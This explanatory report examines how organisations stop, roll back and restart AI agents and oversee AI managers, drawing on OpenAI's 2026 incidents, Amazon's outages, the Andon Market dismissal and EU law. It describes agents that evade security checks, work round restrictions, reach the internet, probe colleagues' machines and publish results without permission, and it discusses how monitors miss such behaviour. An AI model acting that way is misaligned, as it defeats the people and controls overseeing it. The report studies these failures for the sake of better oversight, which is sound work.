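A time limit ends an agent's run even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. This matters because Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of the incidents in another collection. Suppose an agent runs for eight hours at a time and a fault is equally likely to begin at any moment. The agent then continues for four hours on average after the fault begins. A two-hour limit cuts this to one hour, but it also interrupts any legitimate task that takes longer.

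The retailer could make its agent's permission to pay refunds expire every hour unless a supervisor looks at a few recent refunds and renews it. On the Saturday of the database fault, a check at 10 a.m. would probably have revealed the problem after £600 of overpayments. The problem eventually cost £1,900. Twelve five-minute checks a day would take an hour of the supervisor's time. If the supervisor started renewing the permission without looking at the refunds, the firm would gain almost nothing from the checks.

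A cap on the number of agents reduces the harm they can do before a stop takes effect. If 1,200 agents each take an action every five seconds, they take 8,400 actions during a 35-second halt. With a cap of 100 agents, they take 700. But work that 1,200 agents could finish in an hour would take 100 agents 12 hours. The cap also has to count agents that other agents have started, or the number running could be much higher than the cap.

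Linked shutdown means stopping one agent also stops every agent it has started. It saves staff from tracing those agents during an emergency, but it also destroys good work. If an agent has started 50 others and only one of them is misbehaving, stopping the whole group ends 49 healthy runs. That may be worthwhile if the behaviour can spread between agents, as it did among OpenAI's agents in July. If the fault is clearly confined to one agent, stopping only that agent loses less work.

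Practice drills show whether these measures work. Staff order a stop as they would in an emergency, and someone records how long it takes for the last copy to end. If clerks can handle refunds in the meantime, a ten-minute drill costs the retailer about £33, so monthly drills cost about £400 a year. Without the clerks, they would cost £2,000 a year.

Even a perfect record in a few drills is weak evidence. If every one of n drills succeeds, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

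1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 successful drills, the stop's true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. After 300, that upper limit falls to 1%. No firm will wake its staff for 300 drills, but software can test the technical part of the stop every night on a harmless job. The firm can then save full drills for testing the steps that people carry out.

Those drills should include a failure of the automatic stop. In September one failed at OpenAI, and a drill could have shown beforehand whether the responders knew to stop the run themselves. Managers could disable the automatic stop in a safe test, without telling the responder, and measure how long the manual stop takes. They should hold some drills at night or at weekends, when responders have fewer people to ask.

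Replaying an old incident is a weaker test than stopping a live run. When OpenAI ran July's activity through its new monitoring, the security team received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the replay didn't require anyone to make a decision or stop a live run.

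Drills are also useful when two organisations share responsibility for a system. OpenAI has said it will review the conditions for stopping tests that outside partners run on its models, and how those partners report incidents. A joint drill would show whether the partner can end a test without OpenAI's help and, if it cannot, whether anyone at OpenAI responds.

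## Repairing the damage and restarting

When the responder paused the refund agent at 12:10, the order database was still wrong, some customers had received too much money, and complaints kept arriving. Staff should first preserve the evidence and find everything the agent changed. They can then restore the data, tell the people affected and handle refunds without the agent while managers decide whether to restart it.

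### Preserving evidence and restoring data

Repairs can destroy evidence. When staff rebuilt the server that OpenAI's agents had misused in July 2026, they kept the old server's contents but, as OpenAI acknowledges, cleared the agents' message board. The retailer should copy the faulty database and the agent's log before anyone corrects a price, because staff will need both to test a repaired agent.

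The log lists the refunds, but other systems may have used those records. For example, a second agent may have barred customers with large refunds from the loyalty scheme. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, calls rollback the rarest capability. In most of the systems it covers, staff who discovered a bad record could not list the decisions based on it. To make that possible, the software has to record what information each action relies on when the action is taken.

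Restoring a backup can erase other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had a second writer edit a file after an agent had changed a different paragraph. Restoring the earlier copy removed both edits every time, while a tool that merged the versions removed only the agent's. When both edits were on the same line, the tool left the conflict for a person to settle. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the original would not have revealed the loss.

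These were small tests on made-up data, so they don't show how often restoration goes wrong. But the retailer would have the same problem if it restored Friday night's database, because it would lose Saturday's orders along with the wrong prices. Staff should correct the affected entries instead.

### Effects that no rollback reaches

According to Waghmare and Sufi, staff can restore something exactly only if they have a complete record of its earlier state and the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup provides the record, but staff cannot undo an email that a customer has already read.

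In 2026 an OpenAI model that should have reported its results only in the company's internal chat also posted them on a public website. The results concerned a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but competitors had already seen the method. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lists six later record-setting entries that cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. The disclosure did little harm, but closing the post could not undo it, and the same would have been true if the post had contained medical records.

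Staff can offset some effects that they cannot undo. The retailer can ask customers to return the overpayments, and a firm whose agent reveals a password can change the password. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes pairing each action that affects an outside system with a second action that compensates for it, and requiring explicit authorisation when no compensating action exists. It acknowledges that current systems fall furthest short of its design on rollback.

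People may disagree about what they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi used a five-step scale, from "no effect" to "irreversible", to rate 536 software tools that agents can use. They rated 115 irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved towards irreversible. One reason was uncertainty about whether to count outsiders who might see a change. A firm should settle such questions before it gives an agent a tool.

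### Telling people and keeping the work going

People can protect themselves only if they know what happened. By late October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. An organisation that receives such a notice can search its logs and replace its credentials. Similarly, the retailer can tell customers on Saturday afternoon that some refunds are wrong, before it has exact figures, and send the corrected amounts later.

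Somebody has to handle new complaints while the agent is paused. If testing it takes three 12-hour days, the pause costs the retailer £7,200 if it has kept its trained clerks and £36,000 if it hasn't. A firm that has cut those staff will be under pressure to restart the agent before it understands the fault.

### Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. During one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026).

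An internal Amazon briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) adds that the note mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The Financial Times reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes was no longer in the document when staff met to discuss the outages.

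Amazon gives a narrower account, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and says its systems let one user's error have too wide an effect.

The two accounts are partly compatible. The note covered several months, while Amazon was discussing one week of outages. The note also covered AI-assisted changes, which could include an engineer acting on an AI tool's advice. But it is hard to call the cause unrelated to AI when an AI tool gave the bad advice. The wiki might also have misled a person who read it directly, although they might have noticed that the page was old.

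Accounts of what Amazon changed also conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents that set out a temporary reset for about 335 critical retail systems, with "controlled friction" for software changes. Amazon's denial could be literally true if the reset applied to all changes, whether or not engineers had used AI.

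### Does added review restore control?

A senior engineer could have caught the mistake at Amazon only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance, which addresses the cause more directly than requiring another approval would.

Reviewers also need time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of proposed code changes was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

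| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Most of the extra work was therefore approved with no visible sign of checking, though reviewers may still have read it carefully. Engineers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn, however, that their measures miss many defects and outages.

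Other evidence also suggests that review suffers as volume grows. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), heavily loaded reviewers described problems that can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, people reviewed under 30% of the changes from "fleet operators", the study's most automated group of contributors, down from about 50% in early 2024. The review rate for changes without signs of AI use stayed at about 80%.

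A firm can estimate whether a new approval rule will create a queue. Suppose ten senior engineers can each review six changes a day properly, or 60 in all. If 90 AI-assisted changes a day need approval, 150 will be waiting after five days, unless reviewers spend a third less time on each. If only the 30 changes that affect critical systems need approval, the engineers have time to spare. Added review can restore some control if the firm limits it to what reviewers can handle. Amazon's reported focus on critical systems might do this. He and colleagues recommend that firms decide in advance which changes may skip human review and set targets for how thorough reviews should be.

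### A model withdrawn and restored

In a post dated 20 July 2026, OpenAI described withdrawing an AI model from its own staff and later restoring their access. The model could work unaided for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Its persistence also caused trouble, because it often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

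Staff saw two serious cases during limited internal use. In one, the model worked for an hour to get past a restriction, then made the public post about the training contest. In the other, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and told the user that it was evading a security check. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed such behaviour, so the company paused access.

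It then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone. If the monitor pauses a session by mistake, the user can resume it. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out. In another, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI may have rated these cases by the damage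 they did, which is a poor guide to the damage a successful attempt would do.

OpenAI restored limited internal access to the model and continued to monitor it. OpenAI says it made the first safeguards deliberately strict and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less. The company had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since access resumed. But its monitoring did not cover the hacking tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face that month, so the model's safe return in one part of the company was little evidence that the others were safe.

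### The August pause

OpenAI's next pause was much wider. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI also slowed down because of early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, although it says Astra was not involved in the break-in.

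OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that staff soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then judged each workload (a training run, test or other job) separately. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Safety and alignment work had priority for the move to more secure systems, and Astra and hacking-related work had to meet the strictest standard. On 18 August many workloads were still paused, and the largest planned training run was on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones.

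Restarting one workload at a time limits the damage from a wrong decision and lets harmless work resume before the most dangerous work does. But workloads that seem safe separately can affect each other. OpenAI's agents had communicated through a shared server, and a check of a single test might have missed this. The company therefore also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and designed its network so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet.

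In September, after that announcement, an agent OpenAI was training still reached the internet. OpenAI had become much better at noticing trouble, and its monitoring caught the agent quickly, but the automatic stop failed. Staff were still not ready for such a failure and took hours to end the run by hand.

### What a restart test should show

Before a restart, someone other than the people who lose money from the pause should check four things.

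| What to show | How the retailer can show it |
|---|---|
| Staff understand the cause | They trace the overpayments to the update that put the order's total beside every item |
| They can reproduce the fault, and the repair removes it | On a copy of Saturday's data, the old agent refunds £180 for a cup and the repaired one refers the case to a supervisor |
| Monitoring catches a repeat | A test refund larger than the item's price alerts the responder |
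| The stop works | The responder pauses the agent during the test, and no more test payments go through |

A successful replay can be luck. OpenAI notes that its model did not always repeat its misbehaviour, because its actions vary and staff cannot recreate the original conditions perfectly. If a faulty system misbehaves in a share f of replays, the chance that it passes n independent replays without any repair is:

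(1 − f)^n

If a fault appears in 30% of replays, a system that still has it will pass ten replays only 3% of the time. If the fault appears in 5% of replays, the system will pass ten 60% of the time, and staff need 59 clean replays to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. They should therefore replay the old version first to estimate how often the fault appears. The retailer's fault occurs whenever the database shows the wrong price, so a few replays are enough.

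Developers may be unable to explain exactly why an AI model misbehaved, and requiring an explanation before restarting could keep a useful system off indefinitely. If they can't explain it, staff should at least know when the behaviour occurs and put a limit outside the model that prevents the harm. The retailer could bring its agent back with a £20 limit per refund and a £500 limit per day, then raise both as supervisors check the results.

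### How many firms have withdrawn an agent?

A widely reported survey by Sinch, which sells cloud communications services, found that 74% of large enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI agent (Carey, *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*, 2026). Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries and six industries, and asked only about agents that communicate with customers.

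Most reports describe the 74% as a share of all the enterprises surveyed, but CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline* gives it as a share of those that had launched an agent. At the time of the survey, 62% of the enterprises had agents in use. If the 74% refers only to those firms, it equals about 46% of the whole sample.

The figure also combines very different events. A firm that reversed a bad update for an hour counts the same as one that abandoned its agent for good. And firms with many agents have more chances to withdraw one. If each agent has a 10% chance of a rollback, independently of the others, a firm with 13 agents has a 75% chance of at least one, even though 90% of agents never need one.

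Among firms with the most mature governance, 81% had rolled back AI agents. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, argues that these firms are "seeing failures sooner", according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. This could explain the higher share. If 90% of firms in both groups had a serious fault, and 90% of the well-governed firms but 80% of the others noticed it and acted, the shares would be 81% and 72%. But well-governed firms might also run more agents or riskier ones. To separate these explanations, Sinch would need to know how many faults each firm had and how long each fault lasted.

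Nearly a third of organisations cited exposure of customer data as the leading cause of withdrawal, and 16% cited being unable to diagnose what went wrong, according to CX Dive. Sinch notes in the Asia-Pacific edition of *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) that without a record of what the agent did, a firm cannot learn from the failure or prove that it has fixed it. Such a firm can switch its agent back on but cannot pass the first two parts of the restart test.

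## AI systems that manage and dismiss workers

Some organisations have put AI systems in charge of people. These systems may hire staff, set their hours, record when they arrive and recommend dismissals. A dismissal is hard to undo because, even if the employer gives the job back a month later, the worker may already have missed a rent payment or taken worse work elsewhere. A person therefore has to check the decision before it takes effect. Someone also has to notice when an AI manager fails to act.

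### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and monitors the shop through security cameras. It also hired the staff after about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each (News Anyway, *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores*, 2026).

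Andon Labs legally employs the workers, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection (Fortune (2026)). The lab says it does not want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone. Its software compares Luna's behaviour with Luna's standing instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in through a chat channel.

On 14 August the lab announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, the first such case it knew of. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the lab's announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, gives the reason as "repeated lateness".

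### How the dismissal came about

The shop's logs and the lab's account show who did what.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Policy | Lab staff asked whether the shop had basic rules, and Luna wrote a handbook |
| Late arrivals | Luna excused them and formally recorded only 6 of the 17 |
| Review | Lab staff asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook |
| First proposal | Luna suggested a documented verbal warning |
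| Further guidance | Lab staff said that formal talks had already taken place, and asked whether the employee was the right fit |
| Second proposal | Luna recommended dismissal |
| Outcome | Lab staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. But an AI model can only work from a limited amount of text at a time, and the handbook was no longer in the text Luna was using. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that Luna replied "no problem at all" to an employee who expected to arrive at 10:45. The employee clocked in at 11:08. On another day the same employee, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed, summarising a report in The Decoder, adds that the employee had bought snacks with the company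 card and left the shop floor without permission.

The Next Web writes that Luna had issued warnings for months. This contradicts Luna's own message, which argued against dismissal because there was "no prior formal step on file". Most likely, lab staff had spoken to the employee in person and nobody had told Luna. If so, the recommendation to dismiss was based on conversations missing from the record Luna was using.

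When the employee later left the shop unattended, Luna noted in the log that this reinforced "the separation already greenlit". Leaving a shop open and empty is serious, but the lab had already approved the dismissal, so this cannot have been a reason for it. Anyone reviewing the dismissal needs the record as it stood when the lab approved it.

### Who decided?

Andon Labs had the right to decide, both as the employer and because its staff could refuse Luna's recommendation. The staff also influenced that recommendation. Luna had just told them it was "ready to go further if you see cause" when they asked whether the employee was the right fit. Lukas Petersson, the lab's chief executive, admitted that this was a leading question, according to Profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*. Because the staff had already shown what they thought, Luna's agreement was weak evidence of what it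 would have recommended on its own.

Andon Labs dismissed the employee on Luna's advice, after prompting that advice. Luna arguably had a larger share in the decision, because Petersson said the lab would step in only if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and under that policy any lawful recommendation goes through. But the lab did not simply accept Luna's first lawful recommendation, which was a warning.

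The lab also replayed the case with seven leading AI models. It found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). If the replays included the leading question, the results may show only that the models followed its suggestion. A better test would replay the case without that question, or with one that suggested keeping the employee.

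A manager who wants to dismiss a worker could keep prompting an AI system until it recommended dismissal, then present that recommendation as neutral. To prevent this, the firm should keep every prompt and every earlier recommendation, and have someone who did not write the prompts review them.

### Would a human manager have acted sooner?

Petersson says that a human manager would have dismissed the employee much earlier, and Felix Carson, who works at the shop, agreed that this was likely. This is plausible, because if the late arrivals were evenly spread, the employee was late for the third time by about the fourth shift. But nobody ran the same shop under a human manager, and human managers also put off awkward conversations. The lab's own staff had spoken to the employee and still waited, though they may have wanted to see what Luna would do.

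The employee needed an early warning, not necessarily an earlier dismissal. A warning might have saved the job, but Luna kept saying that the lateness was fine. The policy counted only unexcused lateness, and an employee who had read "no problem at all" could reasonably believe that the manager had excused it. Luna's leniency therefore made the eventual dismissal less fair, unless the lab's staff had made the position clear in their own talks.

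The delay also exposes a gap in how people supervise AI managers. Software that looks for forbidden actions can easily miss a neglected duty, especially one from a handbook the agent wrote itself. At Andon Market the employee clocked in for each shift, so a simple program could have counted late arrivals and alerted a person at the third, whether or not Luna remembered the policy. Other duties need similar checks. An AI manager that leaves a harassment complaint unanswered for weeks may break no rule that its monitor tests for, while the harm continues.

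Luna remained passive after the dismissal. In July, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, then running on the model Claude Fable 5, logged "no issue". In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), a member of staff called Luna "a damn near non-entity" as a boss.

### Uber and the symbolic reviewer

Delivery and taxi apps have used automated dismissal for longer. They usually call it deactivation. The company closes a driver's account, and the driver can no longer earn money through the app. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami law review, describes a driver for Amazon's delivery service whose account an automated system closed in 2021 after years of good performance. The driver complained and received generic, automated replies.

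Drivers in Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts over suspected fraud. They relied on Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Uber replied that its software only flagged the cases and that a specialist team in Kraków made the decisions. A district court accepted this in 2021.

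On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had also not shown that its staff had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts, or what qualifications the staff had for judging such cases. The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the drivers. In a second judgment that day, it also required Uber to give drivers information about automated decisions on their work and pay. In October 2023 a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully with the order on account closures.

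Under this reasoning, a decision is still automated if an employee only clicks "confirm". To make it a human decision, the reviewer must examine the case and be able to change the outcome. Andon Labs' staff would probably pass that test, since they knew the worker's history and had spoken to the worker. Their involvement raises the opposite concern, that the AI system may have added little except a second opinion the staff had steered.

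In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, an employer that follows nearly every AI recommendation to dismiss might be unable to argue that its managers make the decisions, even if a manager signs each one.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for people who find work through apps such as Uber's. Its rules on automated management cover self-employed drivers as well as employees. When a platform wants to end a worker's account, it has these duties:

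- A human being must take the decision. The same applies to restricting or suspending an account.
- If an automated system supported the decision, the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day it takes effect.
- The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

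The Directive requires the people who oversee the automated systems to have the competence, training and authority to override them. It also protects these people from dismissal or discipline for doing so, which matters when an employer wants accounts closed quickly.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive cannot directly impose duties on a private company, so a driver in a state that is late still depends on the GDPR and on older national laws, which cover less. Spain has required companies since 2021 to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions, and Italy has required employers since 2022 to tell workers about certain automated systems. Neither law requires a person to make the decision to close an account.

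The Directive also does not cover every AI manager. A shop like Andon Market in Europe would probably fall outside it, because it would employ its own staff and would not arrange work for customers through an app. The Directive still allows software to recommend closing a worker's account, so the protection it gives workers depends on how well a human reviews the recommendation.

### What a real review needs

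Suppose the online retailer uses an AI manager that recommends dismissing one of the two clerks who can still process refunds by hand. This clerk handles 12 cases an hour and the other handles 20. A reviewer who sees only these figures will probably accept the recommendation, because of automation bias and because the figures are correct. But the full record shows that the slower clerk takes all the disputes about chipped plates, which need a phone call to the supplier. The figures also don't show that dismissing this clerk would leave only one person who can process refunds by hand.

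The record should therefore include the worker's own explanation, the evidence behind each score and the treatment of colleagues in similar cases. Comparing colleagues can expose problems that a single case would not. SUCCESS reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. Luna had too few employees for this to prove that sex was the reason, but a reviewer who looked at one contract at a time would have missed the difference.

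Reviewers also need enough time. On a hypothetical platform with 100,000 drivers, 500 commit fraud in a given month. The platform's software flags 450 of them, but also 0.5% of the honest drivers, or about 498 people. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, the platform needs about six full-time reviewers. With only two, each case gets 15 minutes. If careful reviewers clear 95% of the honest drivers and hurried ones clear 70%, the number who wrongly lose their accounts rises from about 25 to about 149 a month.

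Reviewers have to be able to reject the software's recommendations in practice. A reviewer whose manager counts closed accounts as savings will hesitate to keep one open. A firm can track how often reviewers reject recommendations, but a low rate could mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking. The firm could help distinguish the two by planting some clearly wrong recommendations, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for other kinds of oversight, provided it never acts on them.

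Finally, the worker needs a way to appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Even a worker who wins may lose income while waiting. A suspended driver who usually earns £600 a week loses £1,200 if the answer takes two weeks. If the case concerns a few disputed fares, the platform can leave the account open during the review. An allegation of assault may justify suspending the driver at once, because passengers could be in danger, but the platform could pay for the lost time if it clears the driver.

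### Consistency and its limits

Supporters of AI managers can argue that these systems treat workers more equally than human supervisors do. A human supervisor may forgive a friend's lateness and punish a stranger's, or dismiss someone after a bad morning. An AI system can apply one rule to everybody and keep a record of its reasons. Employers can also test it by replaying a case with only the worker's name or sex changed and comparing the answers, which they cannot do with a person.

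Luna enforced rules inconsistently. It excused one employee's lateness until the lab intervened, then logged another late opening as no issue. Yet according to SUCCESS, it tightened the handbook after seeing an employee on camera checking a phone during a quiet hour. Better memory would fix some of this, but a perfectly consistent system would also apply a bad rule to every worker at once. A human manager with a mistaken idea about fraud might dismiss three drivers before a colleague objected, whereas software could flag hundreds overnight.

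An AI manager's standards can also change when the employer replaces the model behind it. In Andon Labs' replays, some models were more likely to dismiss workers than others, so an update could make a manager stricter even if the handbook stayed the same. Petersson warns that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". Before an update, an employer could replay old disciplinary cases and have a person examine any in which the outcome changes.

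Some workers object to an AI boss however fairly it treats them. Carson called working for one disgusting and said he did it because he needed a job. Making the system more accurate would not answer that objection, and a worker who needs the wages cannot easily refuse. The case for using AI to count late arrivals and prompt an early conversation is much stronger than the case for using it to dismiss someone. A mistaken reminder takes a few minutes to correct, and a person can still hear the worker's explanation before anyone considers dismissal.

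## Who answers for a late intervention

In the retailer's Saturday incident, the on-call responder had identified the fault by 11:25 but let the agent overpay customers for another 35 minutes. The responder had no authority over the agent, and the alarm had taken two hours to sound. Managers had decided who held that authority and set the alarm limit months earlier. They might want to dismiss the responder, who is the easiest person to blame because the log records the responder's delay to the minute but not who chose the alarm limit.

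### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Elish examined accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Much of the public blame fell on the operators and the pilots. Yet at Three Mile Island an indicator light had misled the operators about whether a valve was closed. On Flight 447 the autopilot disconnected suddenly, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised.

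Laws that require human oversight may create such scapegoats in advance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green studied 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that they rely on checks people cannot perform, because in experiments people often accept wrong advice from software and overrule good advice. A human signature then makes a faulty algorithm look safe and moves responsibility from the agency that adopted it to the official who used it. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

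One reply is that a named person with real authority still prevents some harm. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers rejected between 45% and 76% of an agent's harmful requests, depending on the screen they used. Without a reviewer, every request would have gone through. But the result doesn't answer Green's demand for evidence, because a firm that has never tested its reviewers cannot know how many harmful requests they catch.

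If an agent makes 100 harmful requests in a year, a reviewer who catches 76% of them will miss 24. A firm that dismisses the reviewer over one of those misses will probably hire someone who misses about as many. The psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), recommends asking whether another person with the same training and information would have acted the same way. If so, dismissing the individual does not fix the problem. The retailer's responder passes this test, because a colleague without a decision right could not properly have paused the agent either.

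### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Vasquez had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

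The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against their growing complacency. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and rarely reviewed the in-car video that could have revealed phone use.

Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

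Vasquez had more control than the people Elish describes, since the car had a brake pedal and police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. But a company that asks one person to watch a car that usually drives well should expect that person's attention to lapse. The criminal case dealt with Vasquez's inattention but not with the earlier decisions that had made it more likely.

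Senior managers faced consequences at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then dragged them about six metres while trying to pull over. When Cruise staff met officials the next day, they played a video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the dragging.

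California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the danger of the cars and Cruise's incomplete account of the crash. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff in December. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

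In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month and later absorbed what remained. The consequences reached much more senior people at Cruise than at Uber, possibly because Cruise's car had no safety driver to blame and managers were responsible for what the company told regulators.

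### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on an AI system's deployer and on its provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The duties most relevant to a late intervention apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, reverse its output and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, although knowing about a bias does not remove it.

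*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that assigns oversight to someone without giving them authority would therefore itself break the law, which partly addresses Elish's concern. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities, even if no one has been harmed.

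*Article 73* in the European Commission's text requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to its system, and at most 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect later study of the causes.

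Much of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Start date |
|---|---|
| 14 (oversight) and 26 (deployers) | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| 73 (incident reports) | 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect before December 2027 |
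| 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | 2 August 2025 |

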